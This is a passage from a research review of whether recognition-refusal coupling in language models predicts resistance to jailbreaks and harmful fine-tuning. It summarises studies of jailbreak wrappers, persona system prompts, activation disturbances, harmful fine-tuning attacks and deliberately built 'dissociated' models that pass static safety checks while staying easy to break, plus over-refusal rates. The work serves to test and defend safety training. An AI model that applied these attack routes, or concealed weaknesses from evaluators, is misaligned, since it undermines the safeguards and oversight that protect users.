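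In the larger models, HARC lowered the average attack score from 0.618 to 0.064 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 for Qwen 2.5 72B. But refusals of harmless requests on CoCoNot, a second test of excessive refusal, rose from 2.0% to 7.4% for Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% for Qwen. The claim that HARC doesn't make models refuse too much therefore holds for the smaller models but not clearly for the larger ones.

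All of these results assume an attacker who cannot change the model's weights or its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. Chua and colleagues also used existing attacks, and they acknowledge that someone who knew about HARC might design a better one. Such an attack could start from CodeAttack's approach of hiding the harm from the model, since the coupling has no effect when the model does not recognize the harm.

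The experiment shows that training for coupling can increase resistance, but not that a coupling score predicts resistance, because Chua and colleagues report no coupling scores for the models they trained by other methods. Of their two undefended models, Qwen was easier to jailbreak than Llama, even though its cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions during the answer was higher at layer 27 (0.69, against 0.27 in Llama). However, two models can't establish a trend, and layer 27 is nearer the end of Qwen than of Llama.

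### Why do accurately recognized attacks succeed?

If recognition drives refusal, the harmful prompts that get through should mostly be the ones the model recognizes least. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) collected data relevant to this prediction in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, although they were asking whether a filter that scores prompts for harmfulness would catch successful attacks.

The researchers inserted a short learned marker at a fixed place before the user's message and measured the model's attention to it after the whole prompt had been processed. A classifier trained on ordinary harmful and safe prompts converted these measurements into a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. Fixing the marker's place matters because a jailbreak wrapper, the text an attacker puts around a request, could otherwise change where the measurement is taken as well as the content.

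The main experiment used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in a plain version and a wrapped one, with five families of wrapper. Luo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer all of them without the marker, and a separate safety model judged the answers. Llama gave harmful answers to 5% of the plain harmful requests and 27% of the wrapped ones. The score still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well, although its AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.803.

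Among the wrapped harmful requests, however, the 27 successful attacks tended to score lower than the 73 failed ones. The AUC for predicting success was 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343), so a randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one only 22% of the time.

This makes a filter less useful. With a threshold that blocked about 6% of harmless prompts, the filter stopped 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. Random blocking that stopped the same number of harmless prompts would have caught fewer successful attacks, by a factor of about 2.6.

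The result is more encouraging, though, as evidence about recognition coupling. Successful attacks score lower than failed ones, which is the wrong order for a filter but is what we would expect if recognition leads to refusal. Suppose harmless prompts score below 0.3, harmful ones score between 0.4 and 0.9, and the model refuses whenever the score is above 0.6. The score then separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, with an AUC of 1. But every successful attack scores lower than every failed one, so the AUC for predicting success is 0. The model recognizes all the harmful prompts, but recognizes some too weakly to refuse them.

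Refusal can also fail when recognition is strong. In Llama, DAN prompts activate the harmfulness direction but suppress the refusal direction. If most jailbreaks worked this way, successful and failed attacks would have similar harmfulness scores, and the AUC for predicting success from those scores would be near 0.5. Recognition can also come too late, as it does with PAIR, and a score taken from the prompt would miss it.

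The AUC of 0.220 suggests that weak recognition explains many of the successes in this experiment, but it can't explain all of them. Reversing the harmfulness score would predict success with an AUC of 0.780. When Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same internal measurements to predict success directly, it reached an AUC of 0.930, and 0.875 on wrapper families not included in its training data. So the measurements contain information about success that the harmfulness score leaves out.

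The evidence is also correlational. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that wrapping weakens the features behind the score and separately changes whatever governs compliance. Some requests may also be milder, which could make them harder to recognize as harmful and more likely to be answered. The negative relationship remained when they controlled for each request's score and answer without a wrapper, so differences between requests probably don't explain all of it.

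Four other ways of reading the model's internal state gave AUCs for success between 0.145 and 0.248. Tests with seven stronger attacks and two judges produced 14 results, six clearly below chance and none clearly above it. These results are not fully independent because the tests reused the same requests. The labels are also uncertain. A second judge counted only 14 of the 27 successes as harmful, although the AUC for success stayed at 0.220.

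Their AUCs for success, given for three models, can also serve as a rough measure of recognition coupling. The further the AUC falls below 0.5, the more closely refusal follows recognition.

| Model | AUC for success, using the model's own harmfulness score | Wrapped harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.078 | 10% |
| Llama | 0.220 | 27% |
| Mistral | 0.470 | 70% |

The models whose refusals followed recognition more closely were harder to jailbreak, as the coupling argument predicts. But the comparison covers only three models, and Qwen's AUC is based on 10 successful attacks. Both columns also come from the same attacked answers, so the AUC did not predict the attack results in advance. A proper test would measure how closely refusal follows recognition on one set of attacks and compare that with the success rate on another set.

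Some disguises completely prevent harmful prompts from being recognized. When Luo and colleagues applied simple encodings to both harmful and harmless prompts, the AUC for telling them apart fell to about 0.5, which is chance level.

### Prediction across prompts, states and models

Most of these results compare prompts within one model, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how it compares with other models. A relationship that holds within every model can disappear or reverse across models. Suppose harmful prompts have recognition scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 in model A, which refuses prompts scoring above 0.8, and from 0.3 to 0.7 in model B, which refuses those scoring above 0.4. Within each model, the prompts with low scores succeed. But model A has a higher average score and refuses only a quarter of the prompts, while model B refuses three quarters.

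A third level, between these two, is the same model in different operational states. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the text of each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt. They compared a default state with five states in which the prompt gave the model a personality, such as open, conscientious or anxious. These prompts are unrelated to safety, and without a jailbreak the models refused every harmful request in all six states.

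In 18 of 21 combinations of model and jailbreak, at least one personality made the attack more successful than it was in the default state. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 2% of requests by default and 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. The 13-billion-parameter version had a rate of 14% in both states, so it was more vulnerable than the 7B model by default but less vulnerable with the conscientious prompt. A single coupling score for each model, measured in the default state, can't predict both rankings. HARC's tests hold the system prompt fixed, so they don't measure this variation.

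Park and colleagues then looked for an internal signal that tracks these differences in Llama 2 13B. They recorded the activations just before each answer, for 50 requests in each of the six states, and trained a linear probe to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones. They call the direction it learned a refusal-related axis. A state's average position along this axis correlated with its attack success rate (r = 0.94).

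The way Park and colleagues built the axis makes a high correlation likely, because they trained the probe on jailbreak outcomes from the same six states. If the probe gave every success a 1 and every failure a 0, a state's average score would equal its attack success rate, and the correlation would be exactly 1. The actual probe had an AUC of about 0.976, so it was close to that case. Park and colleagues correctly point out that they never trained the probe to predict the rates of whole states, but those rates are averages of the outcomes they did train it on.

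A fairer test used 15 role prompts that people had shared online, such as instructions to act as a philosophy tutor. For these new states, the AUC fell to 0.890 and the correlation to 0.61, which means the axis accounted for about 37% of the variation in attack success. The axis therefore had predictive power for states the probe had not seen, but the test covered only one model and one attack. The result is also weak evidence about coupling, because the probe learned whatever distinguished success from failure, and nobody measured how much that had to do with recognizing harm. Park and colleagues do not claim that the axis causes attacks to succeed or fail.

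Prediction between models doesn't need access to activations at all. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 79 models from many developers using only their outputs. They sent every model the same test prompts and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two models is then the typical distance between their answers to the same prompt:

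D = √( average over prompts of ‖a − b‖² )

Here a and b are the two models' average answers to a prompt, in numerical form. These distances were used to build a map in which models that answer similarly are close together. A new model's attack success rate was then predicted from the known rates of other models on the map.

They repeatedly split the models at random, using 50 to build the predictor and 29 to test it, and tried to identify the most vulnerable quarter. They scored this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for guessing. With 50 test prompts, the map alone scored 0.87. Combining it with the share of those prompts that had jailbroken the new model raised the score to 0.94, but 84% of the combined predictor's weight was on the direct results, so the higher score relies mostly on a small test attack.

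The map contributed most when there were very few prompts. With five, it scored 0.67 and the direct results scored 0.59. With 10 or more, the map predicted attack success rates less accurately than a standard statistical model that estimates each model's vulnerability from its responses to the test prompts. The random splits also could place close relatives of a test model in the training group, which makes the task easier than predicting results for a model from an unfamiliar developer. However, with five or more prompts, the combined method beat the average for the same developer's other models, so family resemblance can't be the whole explanation.

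Helm and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 system prompts for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, whose attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80% depending on the system prompt. The combined method scored 0.62 with five prompts and 0.86 with 50. It can therefore compare one model under different system prompts, in addition to comparing different models, but it needs more prompts to do so equally well.

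A map built from harmless test prompts predicted attack success about as well as one built from a typical category of harmful prompts. Helm and colleagues take this to mean that the map captures a model's general behaviour rather than its weakness to particular kinds of request. General behaviour probably also reflects who trained a model, when and how thoroughly. A coupling score could correlate with resistance across models because both reflect these same factors, even if coupling did nothing to stop jailbreaks. To be useful to a developer, the score would have to predict resistance better than the models' ordinary answers and a few dozen test prompts already do.

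## Does tight coupling protect against harmful fine-tuning?

Harmful fine-tuning gives an attacker more freedom than ablation or adversarial prompts, because training can change any weight in the model. Recognition coupling probably offers little protection, since Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning can disconnect a model's recognition of harm from refusal while leaving the recognition intact. Cost coupling looks more promising, and SEAM is designed to provide it against harmful fine-tuning.

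### SEAM's own results

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Llama 2 7B chat model and a SEAM version of it on harmful examples. They used five attack strengths, which differed in how far each training step moved the weights. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score for a model's answers, from 0 to 100, and capability is the average score on four standard tests. Before the attacks, both models scored about 5 or less for harmfulness and about 51 for capability.

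| Attack strength | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, undefended | Capability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 5 (strongest) | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

The undefended model became harmful and lost almost no capability. The SEAM model never became harmful, and the two strongest attacks reduced its capability to roughly chance on four-option questions. These results are averages over 20 trials with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of the SEAM model's capability was at most 1.4 points. A second judge, GPT-4o, found harmful content in at most 2% of the SEAM model's answers.

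But the collapse in capability explains only part of SEAM's resistance. Under the weakest attack, SEAM's harmfulness was 45 points lower than the undefended model's, although it lost only about 3 points of capability, so it resisted that attack mainly by staying safe. It also stayed safe when Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data. With a fifth of the examples harmful, harmfulness reached 76.6 in the undefended model and 9.5 in the SEAM model. SEAM's capability was 50.8, practically the same as before the attack, although they describe the result as "graceful utility degradation". The protection here probably comes not from coupling but from the other two terms in SEAM's loss, which make harmful answers less probable and refusals more probable.

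The earlier ratio of capability lost to refusal removed is also unreliable when a defence works this well. At strength 3, SEAM lost 11.6 points of capability. Its harmfulness rose by either 1.7 or 0.5 points, depending on which of two published starting scores is the baseline, so the ratio is either 6.8 or 23. At the other strengths, harmfulness fell, so the ratio is negative.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its capability stays above 30. None of their main attacks compromised the model trained with SEAM. When they used categories of harm left out of SEAM's training, the weakest attack narrowly succeeded, raising harmfulness to 11.7 and leaving capability at 49.7. The undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1 under the same attack. This suggests that SEAM's protection against weak attacks depends partly on training on similar harms.

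Fine-tuning on sensitive but harmless questions didn't cause the collapse. Afterwards, the SEAM model scored 52.4 for capability and refused 98% of unsafe prompts, while the undefended model refused 90% after the same training.

Wang and colleagues also report that SEAM remained effective when the attacker added a term to preserve performance on benign tasks. They leave attacks that optimise for a specific harmful task while preserving capability to future work. These attacks matter most for cost coupling because they test its weakest premise, that no attack avoids the damage.

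### What independent tests found

Defences against fine-tuning have often looked worse once outsiders tested them. Hossain and colleagues, citing *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), say that unreliable evaluation had already led to contested and overturned conclusions. The data-order bug in TAR's original tests shows how easily that can happen. Hossain and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, who observed that inventors often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while outside testers found that state-of-the-art defences resisted several hundred.

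TamperBench tested nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Two of the attacks train on harmless data, to imitate a developer who weakens safety by accident. Three use ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, one of them in French, and three combine harmful data with a jailbreak-like framing. The last one optimises the numbers that represent the input and leaves the weights unchanged.

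The outcome of a fine-tuning attack depends heavily on its settings, so they ran an automated search of 40 trials for each model and each of the eight training attacks. They discarded any trial that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its starting value. Of the remaining trials, they kept the one with the highest harmfulness score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model refuses and how specific and convincing its answers are.

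Every model failed, with worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks, with worst cases between 0.86 and 0.90. One attack with a jailbreak-like framing was the most effective on 14 of the 21 models, averaging 0.84, but plain harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82. Smaller searches on two larger models gave similar results, with harmfulness reaching 0.86 in Qwen3 32B and 0.93 in Llama 3 70B.

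The utility bound substantially changed what counted as success. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B under one attack scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, and a model that damaged is unlikely to help anyone do harm. The bound is rather noisy, though. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, so a score of 45% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the bound allows a drop of 4.5 points. Some successful trials may have damaged the model slightly more than the bound allows and passed by luck. Such luck can't explain the general result, because harmful fine-tuning succeeded on so many models.

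They also compared changes in harmfulness and capability across 48 combinations of model and attack. The rank correlation was −0.39, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (unrelated orders) to 1 (the same order). Attacks that made a model more harmful tended to damage its capability somewhat more. This is roughly what we would expect from weak cost coupling, although the correlation reflects differences between models as well as differences between attacks.

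A model can also score low on harmfulness after an attack because it is less capable. Under malicious attacks, Qwen3 0.6B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 and Qwen3 8B had 0.84 (both before assistant training), but they refused similar shares of harmful requests, 12% and 10%. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. If a coupling score happened to be higher in small models, it would seem to predict resistance across this group, but it would really be predicting the effect of model size.

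### How the defended models did

The table compares versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. The defended versions use the weights that each defence's inventors released. CRL, a method related to circuit breakers, pushes apart the representations of harmful and harmless text.

| Version | MMLU-Pro before attack | Worst-case harmfulness | Requests refused after malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
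| Undefended | about 0.45 | 0.88 | 10% |
| Circuit breakers | at least 0.40 | above 0.74 | about 9–13% |
| CRL | about 0.45 | 0.87 | about 9–13% |
| TAR | 0.18 | 0.76 | 38% |

Circuit breakers kept the model's capability but didn't make its refusals more durable. After the attacks, the model refused about as often as one with no defence. The versions trained with ReFAT and latent adversarial training did no better on this measure.

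TAR was the only defence to lower the worst case noticeably, by 0.12, and its refusals survived better, but the model lost most of its measured ability. Before any attack, it scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among the ten options scores 0.10. Part of this drop is due to format, because the model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the answers by meaning instead, the score rose to 0.24, still far below the undefended model's 0.45.

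So it's hard to tell how much of TAR's advantage comes from resistance, though the higher refusal rate is evidence that some of it does. The size of the advantage also depends on the grader. TAR looks much stronger under a second automatic grader, which gave it an average harmfulness score of 0.41 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

They then trained seven defences themselves on each of three models. TAR lowered average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama 3 chat model and had no effect on the other two models. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet average harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70. A model can evidently fail a multiple-choice test completely and still learn to write harmful answers. Much of the drop in MMLU-Pro scores came from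 odd failures, such as copying the worked examples in the prompt.

Hossain and colleagues didn't test SEAM, but one of the seven defences they tested works on a similar principle. Self-degraded defence (SDD) trains a model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later harmful fine-tuning damages its general ability. When they checked their implementation, they saw this damage under some small attacks. But when they searched over attack settings, SDD's average harmfulness came within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both the Llama 3 and Qwen3 chat models. The 10% bound meant that each of these attacks preserved most of the model's capability.

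This is the most direct evidence against relying on cost coupling. An evaluator who measured capability loss under the first attack would have called SDD tightly coupled, but a search found other attacks that avoided most of the loss. SEAM might not fail in the same way, because it directly trains the gradients to oppose each other, whereas SDD relies on its irrelevant answers to cause the damage indirectly. Hossain and colleagues also only partly reproduced SDD's published results, and had to train it with larger steps than in the original work to see much effect.

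The defences did better when the attack was weak. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to a short training run with 2% harmful data and tuned two defences against it. One, Booster, lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in Llama 3 8B before chat training. The other, a simplified version of TAR, lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 in the Llama 3 chat model. Harmfulness was at least 0.82 in every case under the full-strength attack. The defences raised the amount of harmful training an attacker needs, which may help a company that limits what its customers can do, but helps much less when the attacker has the weights.

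Nobody computed a coupling score for these models, so TamperBench can't show whether one would have predicted the results. The worst-case results for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights all lie within 0.04 of one another, so ranking them would be hard even with a perfect measure of coupling.

### Why opposing gradients can't block every route

Some geometry shows how much protection SEAM's opposed gradients can give. Suppose the cosine between the harmful gradient g_h and the benign gradient g_b is −c, where c is between 0 and 1. Let b be the benign gradient scaled to length 1. The harmful gradient then splits into two parts:

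g_h = ‖g_h‖ ( −c b + √(1 − c²) u )

Here u is a direction of length 1 at right angles to b. The first part raises the benign loss when the weights move against g_h, but the second part does no such damage. If the weights move a small distance η against u, the benign loss changes by approximately −η (g_b · u), which is zero because the two are at right angles. The harmful loss still changes by

−η (g_h · u) = −η ‖g_h‖ √(1 − c²)

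and so it falls. Relative to the whole harmful gradient, the part that leaves the benign loss unchanged has length √(1 − c²).

| Cosine between the gradients | Relative length of the harmless part | Distance needed for the same fall in harmful loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 1.2 times as far |
| −0.9 | 0.44 | 2.3 times as far |
| −0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 times as far |
| −1 | 0 | impossible by this route |

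Even a cosine of −0.9 leaves 44% of the gradient's length available. Such opposition slows harmful learning near the starting point, but it blocks this route only if the cosine is exactly −1.

Training is unlikely to reach complete opposition. In Wang and colleagues' derivation, the gradient of the cosine term depends on two vectors of length √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine. The push towards opposition weakens as c approaches −1, so at some point the other terms in the loss will outweigh it.

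The calculation describes only small steps. If an attacker has to move 7 times as far, curvature is more likely to damage the model in ways the first-order formula leaves out. The calculation also treats capability as a single loss, but a model has many abilities, each with its own gradient. The part of the harmful gradient that preserves all of them can be shorter than the part that preserves only their average. However, the attacker only needs to preserve the abilities that are useful for the harm in question. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM survived an attack designed to preserve benign performance, which is some evidence that these complications help the defender in practice. So the geometry shows that opposition can't guarantee protection, but it doesn't show that SEAM is easy to break.

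*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that updates which restore harmful behaviour exist in many nearly perpendicular directions throughout a model's weights, which makes defence harder. An overlap score compares benign training updates with only one harmful update or a small sample of them, so it covers few of these directions. A benign gradient also can't strongly oppose all of them. If N harmful directions are exactly perpendicular to one another, the squares of their cosines with the benign gradient add up to at most 1, so the more strongly the gradient opposes one direction, the less it can oppose the others. With 100 such directions, the average squared cosine is at most 0.01, so a typical cosine is no larger than about 0.1 in size.

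Lu and colleagues found a similar problem with measuring how far the weights have moved. In one experiment that kept the weights close to their starting point, a model's harmfulness score rose from 8 to 73 out of 100 between two points in training, while its distance from the original weights stayed at about 0.9.

Their own defence avoids the problem by keeping the model's final activations on a few harmful questions close to their original values during fine-tuning. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, average harmfulness was 5.7 with this defence and 70.7 with none, and performance on the benign tasks was the same. The defence is durable without cost coupling, since nothing in it makes harmful learning damage capability. However, it only works if the defender runs the training.

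### Similarity between safety data and later data

Training data might explain why some models keep their safety longer than others, if coupling doesn't. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safety training wears off faster when its examples resemble the later fine-tuning data.

To test this, they trained Llama 2 base models to follow instructions and added different selections of safety examples. They measured how similar two examples were by the cosine between their activations in a model without safety training. For each later task, one version of the model got the safety examples most similar to that task's data and another got the least similar. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from each version with 5,000 safety examples.

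| Later training | 7B, similar | 7B, dissimilar | 13B, similar | 13B, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (average over tasks) | 7.0 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 10.3 |
| Harmful answers | 67.0 | 69.7 | 80.7 | 76.3 |
| Requests for lists | 74.3 | 71.7 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| General instructions | 44.7 | 39.7 | 52.8 | 48.7 |
| Summaries of conversations | 39.0 | 35.7 | 80.3 | 70.0 |

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that dissimilar safety data consistently gives more durable safety, by up to 10.33 percentage points. The direction is fairly consistent, but the effect is small, and it reverses for the 7B model trained on harmful answers. Judging by the scores, the test appears to have used about 300 prompts, so a single score near 67% would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, and most of the gaps are not much larger than that. The 10.33-point gap is for the 13B model trained to summarise conversations.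 Before any later training, the versions of that model with similar safety data already gave harmful answers about 6 points more often on average.

The gap is larger on harmful data, though they don't highlight this. With only 1,000 safety examples, the 13B model reached 89.3% with similar data and 77.7% with dissimilar data. But with the same number of examples, all versions of the 7B model rose from about 21% to at least 70% within the first few steps of harmful training, so dissimilar data barely delayed the rise.

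The amount of safety data seems to matter more. After the 7B model learned to summarise conversations, it gave harmful answers to 47.7% of prompts with 1,000 dissimilar safety examples, 35.7% with 5,000, and 29.7% with the full set of about 7,700. A coupling measure that appears to predict durability might only reflect how much safety training each model received.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that data similar to the safety examples activates the same internal pathways, so later training on it changes the weights on which safety depends. If so, overlap between safety and later learning makes safety easier to erase, whereas under the cost-coupling argument overlap should protect it. Both could be right in different cases, and mode subspace overlap can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't capture sign.

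The similarity between a model's safety data and the fine-tuning data can't explain much about deliberate attacks, because an attacker with the weights chooses the fine-tuning data. Similarity is more useful to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers. The company could compare a customer's data with the safety data of several candidate models and pick the model least likely to be affected.

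### Refusals as outliers

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, look instead at how models word their refusals. Chat models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases. In two models the researchers examined, the most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of answers to ordinary instructions but more than 20% of answers to harmful ones, and for about half in Llama 3 8B. They argue that stock refusals are outliers among a model's outputs, with little connection to the request or to the rest of the model's language, and that this makes them easy to learn and overwrite.

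To test the first half of this, they trained models to answer harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence that had nothing to do with safety. The models learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. They also compared the gradients that different target answers produce at the model's output layer:

| Target answer | Loss | Length of gradient | Cosine with fixed-refusal gradient |
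|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed text | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural response written for the prompt | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

A fixed refusal requires a large change to the output layer, about as large as meaningless text does, while a safe answer that discusses the specific request requires only a small change. The comparison used a single batch of four prompts, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't separate the effects of an answer's length, its connection to the prompt and how natural it is.

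This explanation is closer to the coupling argument than the one based on data similarity. It implies that safety lasts longer when it draws on abilities the model already has, and that a refusal should depend on what the request means. If so, training on natural responses should make safety more durable. Zhang and colleagues call their method for training on such responses NEST. They trained models on several kinds of safe answer, then fine-tuned them on benign data, and measured the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer before and after the second stage. They call the direct-refusal baseline "Hard".

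| Safety data and model | Hard refusals | NEST |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer, Qwen2.5 7B | 49% → 75% | 29% → 59% |
| SorryBench, Mistral 7B | 24% → 87% | 11% → 70% |
| BeaverTails, a third model | 42% → 80% | 35% → 61% |

After fine-tuning, the NEST models were safer than the hard-refusal models in all three settings, partly because they were safer to begin with. In the Qwen model, harmful answers rose by about 30 percentage points with NEST and 26 with hard refusals, so NEST did not slow the loss of safety. In the Mistral model, they rose by 60 points with NEST and 63 with hard refusals. NEST clearly slowed the loss only in the third setting, where harmful answers rose by 26 points, compared with 38 for hard refusals. These results cover only benign fine-tuning, and natural refusals may do no better than hard refusals against someone who is trying to remove them.

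The study also allows a comparison of two predictors of durability. Zhang and colleagues suggest using perplexity, which measures how unlikely the trained model's safe answers are under the original model, and report that lower perplexity generally goes with better retention. Across the nine versions trained in each setting, the rank correlation between perplexity and the share of harmful answers after the second stage was 0.47 for the Qwen model, 0.53 for the Mistral model and about 0.30 for the third. The share of harmful answers before the second stage was more closely correlated with the share afterward, at 0.87, 0.77 and 0.82. In these models, checking how safe a model already was would have predicted its later safety better than the measure derived from the theory.

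## Does a small test attack predict resistance better than a static score?

A static score is measured without changing the model. A developer could instead attack the model briefly before release and use the result to predict how well it will resist longer, stronger or different attacks. Some coupling scores already include such a test, since measuring the capability lost per unit of refusal removed requires removing refusals. Others, such as the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions, are static.

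### Models built to pass static checks

Jiang and colleagues built models that refuse as usual until someone shifts their activations slightly. They call these models dissociated because the models' outward behaviour does not reflect their internal robustness. The training used one fixed shift at a middle layer and kept the models' ordinary answers close to the original models' answers.

The behavioural checks consisted of 60 direct harmful requests, 15 harmful requests in simple jailbreak wrappers and 25 everyday questions. The only sign of a problem came from the wrapped requests, where the dissociated Llama model complied with 5 of the 15 and the original with none. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 16, and the dissociated Gemma model did slightly better than the original, so Jiang and colleagues treat the differences as sampling variation. A larger set of jailbreaks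 might still have revealed a weakness in the Llama model.

The internal check, a classifier, missed the difference because it used activations from during the answer, and a dissociated model's refusals produce much the same activations as the original's. The models differed in their activations just before the answer. On a scale where the original model averages 0 and an openly harmful version averages 1, the dissociated models scored 0.98 or 0.99 at the targeted layer. By the last layer, their scores had fallen to 0.10 in Gemma, 0.41 in Llama and 0.14 in Qwen.

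So a static reading could have told the models apart if it had been taken at the right place along the right direction. But finding that direction would have required an openly harmful version of the same model, which Jiang and colleagues made by harmful fine-tuning. Their experiment therefore rules out relying on the static checks they ran, but it doesn't rule out every possible static score.

### The latent vulnerability score

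To measure how easily a model gives way, Jiang and colleagues propose the latent vulnerability score (LVS), which is the loss of safety per unit of disturbance to the activations. Let y be the model's ordinary answer to a prompt x, and y′ its answer when the evaluator adds a disturbance δ to the activations at one layer. S is a harmlessness score that another model assigns to the answer, with higher values for safer answers. Then:

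LVS(x) = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / ( log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001 )

The evaluator optimises δ for each prompt, within a size limit, to make the model start a compliant answer. The model's score at that layer is the median over prompts. If a disturbance of length 9 lowers harmlessness by 0.6, the LVS is 0.6/2.30, or about 0.26. If the same fall takes a disturbance of length 99, the LVS is 0.13. A disturbance 11 times as long only halves the score because the formula uses the logarithm of length.

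The table gives the LVS at the targeted layer and three attack results. The optimised disturbance in the third column had a larger size limit than the one used for the LVS. The last two columns give the number of harmful fine-tuning steps needed to reach 80% compliance, averaged over three runs. The "similar" data came from the same source as the data used to build the dissociated models, and the "unrelated" data came from a source not used to build them.

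| Model | LVS | Harmful compliance under optimised disturbance | Fine-tuning steps, similar data | Fine-tuning steps, unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 0.22 | 3% | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, dissociated | 0.56 | 54% | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 0.23 | 9% | 16.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, dissociated | 0.71 | 86% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, original | 0.08 | 48% | 25.0 | 18.3 |
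| Qwen 2.5 3B, dissociated | 0.22 | 82% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Within each family, the LVS was 2.5 to 3.1 times higher in the dissociated model. The difference is clear in Gemma and Llama, but in Qwen the 95% confidence interval for the difference on individual prompts runs from −0.10 to 0.22, which includes zero. We would also expect a high LVS in the dissociated models, because they were trained to give way at the same layer where the score was taken.

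Harmful fine-tuning is a more independent outcome. On similar data, every dissociated model had reached 80% compliance by the first check, at step 5. On unrelated data, the dissociated models also reached that threshold sooner than the originals, although Gemma's took 13.3 steps. Jiang and colleagues also tried an automated search for adversarial text, but only on Llama, where it succeeded on 52% of 25 requests with the dissociated model and 16% with the original. So briefly disturbing the activations revealed a weakness that other kinds of attack could exploit and that the behavioural checks had mostly missed.

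The test attack was less successful at comparing model families. Of the three original models, Gemma was the hardest to break with the optimised disturbance and Qwen the easiest, but under fine-tuning on similar data, Gemma broke first and Qwen last. On unrelated data, Llama broke first. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a test attack can separate a sabotaged model from its original and still rank ordinary models wrongly.

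The LVS itself shouldn't be used to compare model families. The dissociated Qwen model and the original Gemma model both score 0.22, yet the optimised disturbance produced compliance on 82% of prompts in one and 3% in the other. Jiang and colleagues warn that the score depends on the size of a model's activations, and they compare it only within a family. Comparing training methods on a single base model would avoid most of this problem, but perhaps not all. For example, circuit-breaker training often makes activations on harmful text much larger, and the size limit on the disturbance grows in proportion to the activations.

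A low LVS is ambiguous too. The openly harmful versions scored close to zero because they had no safety left to lose. A developer would need to consider the score alongside an ordinary refusal rate.

### How common are such models?

The dissociated models pass these static checks but are still easy to break, so passing the checks doesn't guarantee that a model is resistant. These examples don't show how common such models are, but that matters less to an evaluator who receives weights from a stranger, since the stranger could have built such a model on purpose.

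Jiang and colleagues began to address the question of frequency by testing five released models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. They used 60 harmful requests and two interventions, optimised disturbances and a push away from refusal along the model's own refusal direction. They compared each intervention with a control, a random disturbance of the same size.

| Released model | No intervention | Optimised disturbance | Random control | Push away from refusal | Random control |
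|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
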